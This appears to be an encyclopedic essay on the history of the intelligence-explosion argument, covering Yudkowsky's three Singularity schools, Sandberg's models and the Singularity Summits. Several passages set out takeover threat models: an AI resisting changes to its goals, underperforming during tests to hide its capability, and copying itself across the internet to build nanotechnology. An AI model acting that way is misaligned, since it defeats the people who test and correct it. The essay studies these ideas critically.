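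Fermi's pile shows how much the cycle length can matter. On 2 December 1942 its k was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut it down 28 minutes later. The growth was slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. The prompt neutrons alone gave a k of only 0.9946, too low to keep the reaction going. If they alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast.

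Fermi knew all this before he started. He had calculated the layer of bricks at which the pile would become critical, and he pulled the control rod out in small steps. If he had just added bricks to see what happened, he might have destroyed himself and much of the university. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands the improvement of minds well enough to predict and control it as Fermi did the pile. The comparison also understates the danger of AI, because an AI might resist attempts to control it and uranium does not.

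*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, analyzes in general how the length of the cycle, which it calls "generation time", affects growth. If cycles have a minimum length, capability can still grow faster than any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by a fixed date, however large the gain in each cycle. For that, the cycles must shrink so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Cycles of a half, a quarter, an eighth of a year and so on shrink fast enough, since they add up to one year, but cycles of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit.

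Real growth would stop short of infinity, so the result matters mainly for what it implies about real cycles. Designing and making chips takes a long time, as does training a new model, and the paper predicts that many feedback loops will have steps that take months or years. It also predicts that a period of faster-than-exponential growth will end when nobody can shorten the cycle any further. Yudkowsky's case for a timescale of hours or days therefore depends on how much an AI could gain from the quickest loops, such as edits to its own code.

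In 2013 he described three ways in which returns on AI's work on itself might turn out:

- In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Each further gain takes exponentially more effort, and a million machines as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one does.
- In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be in the world economy. Many AIs gradually speed up growth, and no single one matters much. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
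- In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the cycles are short. One AI rewrites its own software and acquires more computers before anyone has built a new chip factory.

In Yudkowsky's example of the third case, the AI then learns to predict how proteins fold, emails its designs to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within three days, and uses the products to build molecular machines. AI systems have since become good at predicting protein structures without any such leap. That counts against treating protein folding as the threshold, but less against the wider claim, because those systems were not general designers that could plan the remaining steps.

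### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Nothing so far settles the value of k. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky tried to turn the question into a research problem for economists, which he called the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which make it more intelligent, and then use the added intelligence in the same way. In *New report*, his announcement of the work, he asked whether this process dies out or blows up. He looked for evidence in two processes that had already improved minds or machines over a long period.

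The first was human evolution, which should have slowed down as brains got better if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. Yet the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the next step, to *Homo sapiens*, took only about 1.8 million. A critic could object that these intervals just reflect where scientists chose to name a species. Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison was oversimplified, but thought the record of brain sizes, tools and campfires also showed steady or slightly accelerating progress.

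Yudkowsky also made a subtler argument, based on the brain's energy use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work on 19 per cent. If more thinking were of little use, natural selection would favour a smaller brain and save the energy. But human brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so he reasoned that better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. More efficient lighting, for example, can raise total spending on light because people choose to use more of it. Yudkowsky accepted that the argument gives a reason to think the returns did not fall off sharply, but no figure for them.

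Evolution also seems inefficient at design. A mutation that improves fitness by 3 per cent has only about a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population and, if it does, takes about 875 generations in a population of half a million. Evolution cannot work toward a distant design, which is why freely rotating wheels are so rare in living things. Yudkowsky argued that engineers who can plan ahead should be able to solve problems that such a process could solve at a steady pace. But evolution had a head start of many millions of years, so his argument is better evidence of how hard the later steps are than of how soon engineers will reach them.

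The more serious difficulty is that human achievements may be weak evidence of how much better human brains are than those of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have not landed on the Moon, but there are far fewer of them, and they cannot pass on knowledge through language. Perhaps our ancestors crossed a threshold when they began to accumulate knowledge, and it can be crossed only once. If so, the gap between human and chimpanzee achievements greatly exaggerates the benefit of a better brain. Yudkowsky conceded that such thresholds might exist, but doubted that all the important ones lay in the past. People cannot copy their skills into one another's heads or rewrite their own brains, and an AI might be able to do both. His reply makes further thresholds plausible but does not show how much an AI would gain by crossing them.

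Yudkowsky's second body of evidence came from hardware. Intel had put exponentially more money and research time into each generation of chips, but the chips' power had grown faster still, even though the engineers' brains had not improved. Yudkowsky thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if chips suddenly became much harder to improve just as machines took over the research. He therefore expected AIs to improve chips faster than people had, at least until they met some new obstacle.

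He expected even more from software. By his figures, the chess computer Deep Blue was rated around 2,700 and performed 11.8 billion calculations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power. Chess is a narrow field, so this is only modest evidence about algorithms for intelligence in general. But it shows that a machine can improve a great deal without better hardware, which an explosion with short cycles would require.

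The history of science offers less support for such a feedback loop. The number of published papers doubles in about 27 years, but Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. One explanation is that problems get harder as fast as new scientists arrive. Another is that each discovery has to wait for the one before it, so adding people cannot speed up the process. If either explanation is right, AIs that were only more numerous would do little better than people.

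Yudkowsky preferred to blame how people organise science and how poorly they can share thoughts. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than fifty thousand people, who voted on their moves. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that human minds combine badly. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, and noted that this substantially weakened the evidence.

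An AI might also have to wait for experiments to run and new instruments to be built. Electronic circuits could in principle run a mind a million times as fast as a human one, so that it did a year's thinking in 31 seconds, but this would not speed up the physical work. Yudkowsky compared such delays to the delayed neutrons that slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's pile. He thought they affected some fields much more than others. Astronomers book every minute on a large telescope, while most laboratories close at night, which suggests that laboratory work depends more on the researchers' thinking than on the equipment. He also thought that an AI would get much more out of existing data than people had.

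The evidence from evolution and hardware gives some reason to doubt a fizzle. It is much less informative about how long a cycle would take, and so about whether a combustion or an explosion is more likely. Yudkowsky allowed that the period before superintelligence might last years or seconds.

### From speed to danger

Yudkowsky wrote that a hard takeoff, or fast intelligence explosion, could turn out well or badly depending on whether the AI's builders had got its goals right. In 2013 he summarised the rest of the argument in three theses.

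The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If a machine can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips, connecting it to something that carries out those actions creates an agent that makes paperclips, however intelligent it is. The agent would have no reason to adopt a better goal, because doing so would mean fewer paperclips. In 1998, Yudkowsky still believed that intelligence leads to morality.

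According to the complexity of value thesis, nobody can reduce what people care about to a short instruction. An AI told to "just make humans happy" might satisfy the instruction and leave out everything else that matters. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals lead to some of the same behaviour. Almost any agent can achieve more with additional matter and energy, and has reason to prevent changes to its goals. An AI could therefore harm people without hostility towards them, because it had another use for the atoms in their bodies.

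Salamon took up several hopes that people might survive anyway.

- An AI might keep people as trading partners. But she thought it could design better partners out of the same material.
- It might ignore people, as people ignore ants. But people have left fewer and fewer things alone as they have learned to make use of them.
- It might preserve human culture. But it could also scrap that culture, as a programmer scraps obsolete code.

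Salamon argued that a mind could lack human values because tastes depend on how a creature is built. People enjoy fruit, for example, while dung beetles enjoy dung. Yudkowsky warned in 2006 that people assume other minds resemble their own even when they say otherwise. In an experiment by Barrett and Keil, people who firmly believed that God can be in many places at once retold stories as if God were in only one. A separate group given similar stories about an imaginary supercomputer made the same kind of mistake to a lesser degree. The experiment is a good reason to distrust one's intuitions about AI, but it does not show what goals an AI would have.

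The argument from the great variety of possible minds has a similar weakness. Engineers do not pick a mind at random, so the rarity of friendly minds does not by itself show that they would fail to build one. Yudkowsky agreed that careful designers can do better than chance. Civil engineers cannot predict how every possible structure will behave, but they can design one bridge that they know will hold. Yudkowsky thought the obvious path to catastrophe was for researchers to assemble an AI from methods that happened to work, without understanding the whole, and be mistakenly confident that it would be friendly.

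Speed matters because people need time to correct mistakes. Yudkowsky thought governments take weeks or months to react, while less powerful individuals take seconds or minutes. If an AI goes from manageable to overwhelming faster than that, people cannot find and correct a fault in its goals. Salamon compared trying to control the process after it had begun to trying to control an atomic bomb in the middle of the explosion. She and Yudkowsky both concluded that the AI had to be designed beforehand to want a good outcome, and that confining an AI with other goals would not be enough.

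### The case in 2025

Yudkowsky restated the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers written with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. In 2013 he had thought that Friendly AI should be possible "in principle and in difficult practice", and that large returns on cognitive reinvestment raised the stakes for better and for worse. The book is more pessimistic and argues that people would fail to align a superintelligent machine, that is, to give it goals they could live with.

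*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a passage quoted in Adler's review, describes the central difficulty of controlling AI as a gap between "before" and "after". Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After, it is strong enough to do both, and its makers must already have succeeded. Engineers in other fields learn from disasters because the survivors can try again. If a test pilot dies, his colleagues can study the wreck and fix the aircraft, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that had killed everyone.

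This argument does not depend on speed. Even if an AI took ten years to pass from "before" to "after", there would still be a first time when people relied on their methods with a machine that could defeat them. The argument also does not require recursive self-improvement, since a company could get a machine to "after" by ordinary research. In the older version, people lose control because events move too fast for them. Here they could fail even with plenty of time, because they had tested their methods only on machines that could not yet take over.

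A slow passage would still help if lessons from weaker machines applied to stronger ones, because engineers could then find most of the faults before the decisive test. Yudkowsky and Soares gave a reason to doubt this in a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*. They argued that nobody knows when an AI will realise that it has an incentive to appear less capable than it is during a test, or where the point of no return lies. So people could cross the gap without noticing, even at a moderate pace. The argument's strength depends largely on how similar the machines on either side of the gap are, and the need to succeed the first time does not settle that question.

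The book's illustrations still involve speed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, described a scenario in which an AI copies itself across the internet, builds robot factories and releases nanotechnology that consumes the surface of the Earth in hours or days. He suspected that the scenario left out practical bottlenecks, and he was unsure whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in a way that matters in practice. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, likewise judged the book's central thesis unproven. Aaronson's doubt about bottlenecks weakens the scenario more than it weakens the one-try argument, which would still hold if a takeover lasted years, but his doubt about goals affects both.

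## Yudkowsky's 2007 division into three schools

In September 2007 Yudkowsky described Kurzweil's case, Vinge's and his own as three schools. He did this first in a talk at the second Singularity Summit, in San Francisco on 8 and 9 September. The index of talks in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* gives the title as "Introducing the 'Singularity': Three Major Schools of Thought" and lists a recording and a transcript. On 30 September the Institute published a blog essay with the same division. In the opening line, which MIRI keeps in its archive, Yudkowsky says he has noticed that discussions of the Singularity seem to be splitting up in this way.

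A week before the Summit, Yudkowsky had used "Singularity" in a single sense. According to Coast to Coast AM's *Artificial Intelligence & The Singularity* (2007), he told the radio programme's listeners that it was the creation of the first smarter-than-human intelligence. He doubted estimates that powerful AI would arrive between 2020 and 2030, because nobody yet understood the human mind well enough.

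Ronald Bailey, the science correspondent of the magazine *Reason*, heard the talk and reported on it in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007). According to Bailey, Yudkowsky explained the idea through Vinge, who had found it hard to write fiction about minds to which people would be like ants. The essay starts with accelerating change. More importantly, Bailey mentioned no contradiction between the schools, although contradiction is the main point of the essay. He wrote that the schools vary on details and quoted Yudkowsky as saying, "They don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other." Bailey had to fit a two-day conference into one article, so this omission is only weak evidence that Yudkowsky left the conflict out of the talk.

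In the essay, Yudkowsky (2007) gave each school a modest core claim and a bold strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Named advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself and so speeds up. The recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, the futurist Alvin Toffler |
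| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Technology will shortly improve on them, and the future will then differ in kind. | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman intelligence would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop. | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress moves to the timescale of transistors and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

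Yudkowsky included only theses backed by an argument. An old FAQ of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, had defined the Singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before its development slows. He asked what followed from this definition. He also mocked a "dreaded fourth meaning", which he said people invent after hearing third-hand that some nerds expect something huge to happen.

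### How the core claims support each other

The core claims do fit together. If technology speeds up, people will probably improve on human intelligence sooner than the recent past would suggest, as the event-horizon school expects. The improved minds can then work on the next improvement, which is another reason to expect technology to speed up.

But an intelligence explosion does not depend on the other schools' claims. It could begin after decades of slow progress, provided that somebody eventually built a machine able to improve itself. Yudkowsky later told Scientific American that he believed productivity was stagnating in developed countries, and that he did not particularly disbelieve analysts who thought Moore's Law had broken down in the 2000s. Muehlhauser (2012), writing for the Institute, said that its case did not assume the continuation of Moore's Law, exponential trends in technology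 or even an acceleration of progress in AI, so by then the Institute was arguing for an intelligence explosion without the core claim of accelerating change.

### Extending Moore's Law to 2099

To show how the strong claims conflict, Yudkowsky imagined a forecaster who makes predictions about 2099 by extending Moore's Law past the creation of smarter-than-human AI. The forecaster contradicts the event-horizon school because he is trying to guess what minds smarter than his own will do. He also contradicts the intelligence-explosion school, which expects faster progress once such minds do the work. Kurzweil had made such a forecast when he predicted 20,000 years of progress by 2100.

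The two schools' forecasts can differ by decades. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 and computers double in speed every 18 months, by 2099 they will have doubled about 47 times and become more than a hundred trillion times as fast. But if the researchers are AIs running on those computers, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the same 47 doublings will take just under three years. Computers will then reach the speed forecast for 2099 in 2032. Physical limits may rule out that speed, but in that case the forecast for 2099 is wrong too.

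However, the conflict is narrower than the essay suggests. Using the curve to predict when AI will arrive doesn't contradict the other two schools' strong claims, which concern what happens afterwards. A self-sustaining loop doesn't always break the curve either, because with small gains and monthly cycles it can run far more slowly than Moore's Law. The contradiction comes from the intelligence-explosion school's strong claim that progress will move to the timescale of transistors.

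The third possible conflict, which the 2099 example leaves out, is between the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky predicted that the first minds smarter than people would keep improving themselves until they were superintelligent. He could not make that prediction if nothing about such minds were predictable. Work on Friendly AI would also be pointless, because its designers would have no grounds for expecting one design to turn out better than another.

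In the essay's example, a person must play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. But a weak player can still be confident that Deep Blue will beat him, and can explain why. A person can sometimes predict the result of a mind's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves, so the chess example doesn't fully support the strong event-horizon claim.

### Whether the schools fit their advocates

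Kurzweil held parts of all three positions. In *Kurzweil, Ray*, an interview about his 2005 book on the management writer Tom Peters's website, he introduced the Singularity as an event horizon in human history that is hard to see beyond. He also expected machines to read and improve their own source code in a design cycle that kept accelerating. He was still willing to date the Singularity because he expected this cycle to continue the existing trend. In Yudkowsky's terms, he accepted all three core claims but only one of the strong ones, so the division describes him quite well.

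Yudkowsky's division describes Vinge less well. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. Vinge (1998) responded in *Singularity* that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", a much weaker claim than "absolutely unpredictable". He also used the other schools' ideas. He quoted Good's argument in 1993, and in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* he started from the exponential improvement of hardware. He asked what its most important application would be if it continued for a few more decades, and answered that it would be creativity and intellect beyond the human level.

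Yudkowsky wrote that Vinge had coined the word "Singularity" and that the event horizon was therefore its original meaning. But Vinge had traced the word to von Neumann, whose meaning was closer to Kurzweil's.

Yudkowsky was also a party to the dispute. He named himself as an advocate of the intelligence explosion, so he could word its strong claim exactly as he believed it. He attributed to Vinge, the only advocate he named for the event horizon, a more extreme view than Vinge had expressed. The strong claim of the intelligence explosion is also a doubtful fit for Good, whose argument supports the core claim but does not commit him to progress at the speed of transistors.

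The essay covers the schools' disagreements about speed and prediction but omits the question that mattered most to the Institute, which was whether people would survive. Neither claim of the intelligence-explosion school mentions danger, and Yudkowsky's example of the feedback loop, people with brain-computer interfaces who design better interfaces, is close to Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines. In a five-minute introduction written for a small conference in the same year, Yudkowsky used the same example but also warned that an AI with nanotechnology might feed the hungry or wipe out the human species, depending on how its makers built it.

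### Sandberg's nine meanings

Anders Sandberg, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made a longer list. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found nine meanings in the literature. Three of them correspond to Yudkowsky's schools. The other six are:

- self-improving technology, in which better tools speed up the making of better tools;
- the emergence of superintelligence;
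- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, for example when posthumans succeed humans;
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings rewards and instability until a crisis comes;
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down;
- infinite progress in a finite time, which few people if any find plausible.

Sandberg agreed that the major groupings were accelerating change, the event horizon (which he called the prediction horizon) and the intelligence explosion. He credited them to Nick Bostrom's contribution to Hanson's 1998 discussion. When Hanson complained in that discussion that many people preferred to talk about their own concept of the singularity, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that he did not see the problem. By 2007 he found it "very annoying" when people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste".

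Sandberg's survey supports some of Yudkowsky's choices better than others. It put Yudkowsky under the intelligence explosion but the Institute under the emergence of superintelligence, because the Institute's website defined the Singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, which requires no feedback loop. Sandberg also described a model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence improves at a constant rate from a very low start. People hardly notice until it crosses the narrow human range, when it appears to leap ahead. Someone could therefore expect a sudden shock from AI while rejecting all three strong claims.

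There is also more of an argument for the inflexion point than Yudkowsky allowed. If the universe holds a finite number of useful facts, each discovery leaves fewer to find, and knowledge follows an S-curve. The forecaster Theodore Modis fitted such a curve to major events in evolution and placed the present about halfway along it, though his data may be poor.

Most of the models in the survey fall under several meanings at once. One equation that Sandberg discussed can even produce both smooth and explosive growth. Let X be knowledge, g a constant, and φ a number that says how strongly existing knowledge helps people to find more:

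dX/dt = gX^φ

Knowledge grows exponentially forever if φ is exactly 1, but becomes infinite at a definite date if φ is above 1. Suppose X starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would double it every year. X would become infinite after about 14 years with φ = 1.1, and after about 144 years with φ = 1.01. In the first ten years, knowledge would grow about 1,300-fold with φ = 1.01 and 1,024-fold with φ = 1. It would be hard to tell these two cases apart from a single decade of noisy data, although they lead to very different futures.

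Kurzweil's equations are close to this boundary. He assumed that spending on computing grows exponentially by itself. Sandberg asked why it should not depend on knowledge too, and wrote that with any such feedback the equations would reach infinity in a finite time. That claim is slightly too strong. One of Sandberg's own examples shows that logarithmic feedback produces only a double exponential, while the square of the logarithm is enough for a true singularity. Kurzweil had argued for a logarithm in an exchange with Moravec and Vinge, because he thought that the value of a network to each user rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. A small change in the equations can therefore turn his smooth curve into a runaway, even if the strong claims contradict each other.

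Sandberg found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and thought this might be the most important and hardest problem in the field. He also pointed out that historical trends could probably neither support nor refute the idea, because they measure a process already under way. This is a good reason to distinguish the schools, since finding a fault in Kurzweil's curves does not establish one in Good's argument.

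### Why the Institute wanted the distinction

Outsiders often missed this point. Bailey described the three schools correctly, but in the same article he wrote that the Institute wanted to ensure the friendliness of an intelligence "spawned by exponentially accelerating information technology". Horgan, a science journalist with an interest in the subject, was still confused when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, the year after the essay appeared.

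When Horgan later asked how his view differed from Kurzweil's, Yudkowsky first said that nobody can use Moore's Law to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem. He thought that smarter-than-human AI "breaks your graphs". He also objected to telling people that they were on course for wonderful times, because a good outcome would take hard work, and the people in a position to do it might have no immediate incentive to. He had left this disagreement about danger out of the essay.

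Other people found the division useful when Kurzweil's plans for Singularity University drew criticism in early 2009. Futurismic reported that Michael Anissimov responded by separating the three schools and placing himself nearer to the event horizon and the intelligence explosion than to Kurzweil. *What I think of the three kinds of technological singularity* (2009), a sceptic's blog post, dismisses the Singularity as either irrelevant or a fairly trivial remark about growth trends, but says that the three schools helped the blogger express his objections more coherently.

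Around 2011, the Institute used the division in *FAI FAQ draft*, part of a planned guide to Friendly AI. The draft lists the intelligence explosion first and accelerating change last, reversing the essay's order. It also omits the core and strong claims, which the essay had used to explain how the schools could both agree and conflict. Readers noticed some of the resulting problems. One commented that many versions of the Singularity are hybrids, such as Kurzweil's. Another pointed out that Vinge's 1993 essay never mentions an event horizon. (Vinge had compared the transition to the centre of a black hole ten years earlier, in *Omni*.) A third objected to the idea that machines would reach the human level and then take off. He expected people and machines to work together, with the human share gradually shrinking, which would produce a different growth curve.

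LessWrong Wiki's *Singularity*, an entry on a site that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing on rationality, repeats the division and says that the site broadly focuses on the intelligence explosion. It names only Good as that school's representative and presents Yudkowsky as the person who observed the split, so a newcomer would not learn that he had taken a side. The Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, still had the same wording in April 2026. Yudkowsky had long since told Horgan that he no longer used "Singularity" because the word had acquired too many incompatible meanings.

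## The Singularity Summits and the parting of the two camps, 2006 to 2013

The Summit's organisers had already combined two of the three schools before Yudkowsky distinguished them at the 2007 Summit. The press release for the first Summit, which Yudkowsky (2006) posted in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, describes the Singularity as a "hypothesized creation of superintelligence as technology accelerates over the coming decades". This definition was loose enough for one event to include both the Institute's subject, the creation of superintelligence, and Kurzweil's, the acceleration of technology.

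### The first Summit, at Stanford

The Summit was a free one-day event in Stanford's Memorial Auditorium on Saturday 13 May 2006. The host was Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which runs degree courses on language, information and intelligence in people and computers. The event had six co-sponsors: the Institute, Thiel's hedge fund Clarium Capital Management, Kurzweil's website KurzweilAI.net, the biotechnology company United Therapeutics, the design studio MINE, and a student transhumanist group. The release gives no funding amounts, so it is unclear who paid most of the cost.

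Kurzweil gave the keynote, "The Singularity: a hard or soft takeoff?" According to the release, he asked whether the takeoff would be gradual or rapid and how humans would stay in control. Yudkowsky also addressed control in his talk, "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion", where he asked how people could shape the explosion for the benefit of humanity.

Their expectations still differed. Kurzweil repeated his date of 2029 for the Turing test and predicted a civilisation billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. He said he had used such models to forecast technology successfully for more than 25 years. Yudkowsky's question included no date and left open whether things would go well.

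Among the other speakers, Smart talked about theories of accelerating change, Bostrom about AI and existential risks (threats to humanity's survival), and Drexler about whether tiny manufacturing systems could build ever more complex ones. The writer Bill McKibben took part from Maine as a life-size three-dimensional image. Todd Davies, the associate director of the Stanford programme, said that some people wanted to hasten the Singularity, while others thought it unlikely or dangerous.

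### Who founded the Summit

Accounts differ on who founded the Summit. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) credits the Institute alone. MIRI, in its archive of the talks, names itself, Kurzweil and Thiel. Singularity University (2012), in its press release about buying the Summit, names the Institute in the first paragraph but Kurzweil and Thiel further down.

In 2006, the Institute's own director, Emerson, had played down its role in the Summit after the life-extension blog Fight Aging! called the Institute the principal driving force behind the event. According to an update in the blog's *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, he wrote that this was only "partially accurate" and that the Summit "isn't an SIAI event". He described it as a Stanford event that the Symbolic Systems Program had organised and the Institute had co-sponsored.

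Emerson had a reason to emphasise Stanford, because a university gave the subject more standing than a small nonprofit could, while the later organisations had a reason to leave it out, especially when one of them was selling the conference to the other. The press release supports Emerson's account of who the formal host was. But it also lists him as a media contact, gives his number for further information, and names him and Thiel as the two moderators. Kurzweil was the keynote speaker, and his website was a sponsor.

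The Institute probably did much of the work under Stanford's name, with help from Thiel and Kurzweil. It is fair to call the Institute, Thiel and Kurzweil the founders because they pushed for the event, but that leaves out Stanford, which hosted it. Being a founder also did not make Kurzweil a joint owner of the later conferences, which the Institute ran and eventually sold.

### What the speakers talked about

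MIRI's archive lists the talks for all seven Summits. The table below counts every entry, including panels, debates and introductions. An entry counts for Kurzweil if it names him, and for the intelligence explosion or Friendly AI if its title mentions either subject or self-improving AI.

| Summit | Entries with Kurzweil | Entries on the intelligence explosion or Friendly AI | All entries |
|---|---|---|---|
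| 2006 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| 2007 | 1 | 2 | 25 |
| 2008 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 2009 | 2 | 1 | 31 |
| 2010 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| 2011 | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| 2012 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 148 |

Yudkowsky gave three of the six talks in the third column. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave one in 2007 on self-improving AI, Salamon gave hers in 2009, and David Hanson gave one in 2010 on why characters are "key to Friendly A.I." Hanson may have used "Friendly A.I." more loosely than Yudkowsky did.

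This rule is strict. A looser one would also take in titles about takeoff, superintelligence, or whether advanced AI will turn out well. That adds nine entries:

- in 2006, Kurzweil's keynote, Bostrom's talk on existential risks, and one by the futurist Max More on whether superintelligence would bring "superwisdom";
- in 2007, Yudkowsky's talk on the three schools and talks by Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Charles Harper;
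- in 2009, a talk by Goertzel on beneficial AI;
- in 2012, one by Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, on the promise and peril of the Singularity.

The total is then 15 out of 148, or about one entry in ten.

A talk's title may also not show its subject. Neither rule counts the 2012 talk by the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, "Why Now? A Quest in Metaphysics", although its abstract combines the intelligence explosion with the idea that people live in a simulation. The records differ as well. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* covers the first six Summits and has 127 entries where MIRI has 131. It omits Yudkowsky's 2010 talk, for example, and includes a debate that MIRI does not list. These differences do not affect the counts in the second and third columns. Every entry counts equally, whether it is a short welcome or a keynote.

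Even so, the change is too large for a few misleading titles to explain. By the looser rule, the share of entries on the Institute's subject fell from a quarter in 2006 and 2007 (10 of 40) to about one in twenty from 2008 to 2012 (5 of 108).

Kurzweil was the only person to appear at all seven Summits, but his school did not take them over. Most speakers belonged to neither camp. Talks in 2011 covered regenerative medicine, swarms of robots and Watson, the IBM computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. In 2012 the psychologist Steven Pinker spoke on the history of violence. Vinge represented the third school in 2008 and 2012.

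The Summits brought the two camps together but led to few direct exchanges between them. MIRI lists one in 2007, when Yudkowsky and two others held a dialogue with Kurzweil. The 2008 programme includes a debate between Kurzweil, Horgan and Glenn Zorpette, but no talk by Yudkowsky. He spoke again in 2009, on cognitive biases and giant risks, and in 2010, on "simplified humanism and positive futurism". In 2011 he returned to Friendly AI.

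### What each side gained

The Summits gave the Institute an audience far larger than its own following. MIRI put the usual attendance at over 800 scientists, entrepreneurs, academics and others. From 2009 the conference alternated between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and by then it had become a source of income. The first Summit had been free, but by August 2012 a two-day ticket cost $635 and the price was due to rise again, according to MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012). If 800 people had paid that price, ticket sales would have brought in $508,000 before costs, compared with the $300,000 raised by the Institute's summer fundraising drive that year.

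In 2009, the conference brought in about $195,000 and donations about $432,000. Muehlhauser wrote in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) that some supporters had bought a ticket instead of donating, or had donated less because they had bought one.

The Summit also seems to have introduced fewer major donors to the Institute than one might expect. Muehlhauser asked nearly everyone who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of the Institute. Of about 35 people who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on the blogs Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, and four named his Harry Potter fan fiction, leaving about ten for all other sources, including seven years of Summits. But the survey covered only people still giving after the Institute had sold the conference and changed direction. Muehlhauser also asked about first contact, and a Summit might have persuaded someone who already knew the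 blogs.

Respectability was probably the larger gain, though it is harder to measure. In his short history of the organisations involved, *The Singularity Wars* (2013), the Institute research associate Joshua Fox wrote that well-known speakers tacitly endorsed the Institute's seriousness, if not its views, by appearing. Michael Vassar, who led the Institute before Muehlhauser, built relationships with the philosopher David Chalmers, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the physicist Max Tegmark. All three spoke at Summits, and MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credits Chalmers's papers on the Singularity with introducing the topic to mainstream philosophers. The 2010 speakers also included Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis.

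The Summit gave Kurzweil a stage and a paying audience every year. He presented his exponential trends, replied to his critics and, in 2012, gave a talk called "How to Create a Mind", which was also the title of the book he published a month later. He needed the arrangement less than the Institute did, since he already had a bestselling book and a popular website. But in a press release from the Singularity Institute (2009), he called the Summit the premier conference on the subject and said that each year's was better than the last.

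### Kurzweil's seat on the board

In 2007, Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* reported that Kurzweil had joined the Institute's board of directors and that Thiel was backing a $400,000 matching challenge. Fox wrote that Kurzweil served "in varying capacities" until 2010, but Fox had taken the dates from Wikipedia and only vaguely remembered seeing Kurzweil's name on the list in 2007.

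Kurzweil's board seat may have meant very little. A commenter under Fox's post believed that Kurzweil had attended at most one board meeting. From the minutes, he thought that Emerson and Kurzweil had misunderstood each other, and that Kurzweil did not know he was on the board for most of his time there. The commenter admitted that his account was second-hand, since this happened before he was around. Minutes can show that a director stayed away, but they are poor evidence of what he knew. The Institute also announced the appointment publicly, so it would be odd if nobody had then mentioned it to Kurzweil.

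Either way, there is no sign that he helped direct the Institute's work, so his board seat is weak evidence that the two camps were ever close, and his departure is weak evidence that they fell out.

### Singularity University and the confusion of names

In the 2009 press release in which Kurzweil praised the Summit, the Institute also introduced him as the co-founder of Singularity University, "backed by Google and NASA". This advertised an organisation that many people would soon mistake for the Institute.

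According to NASA (2009), Pete Worden, director of NASA's Ames Research Center in California, hosted the University's founding conference on 20 September 2008. The founders included Kurzweil, two leaders of the International Space University, and Peter Diamandis, chairman of the X Prize Foundation, which offers prizes for technical feats. Diamandis also spoke at the 2008 Singularity Summit. NASA later issued a clarification because its first announcement might have implied that NASA staff were also founders.

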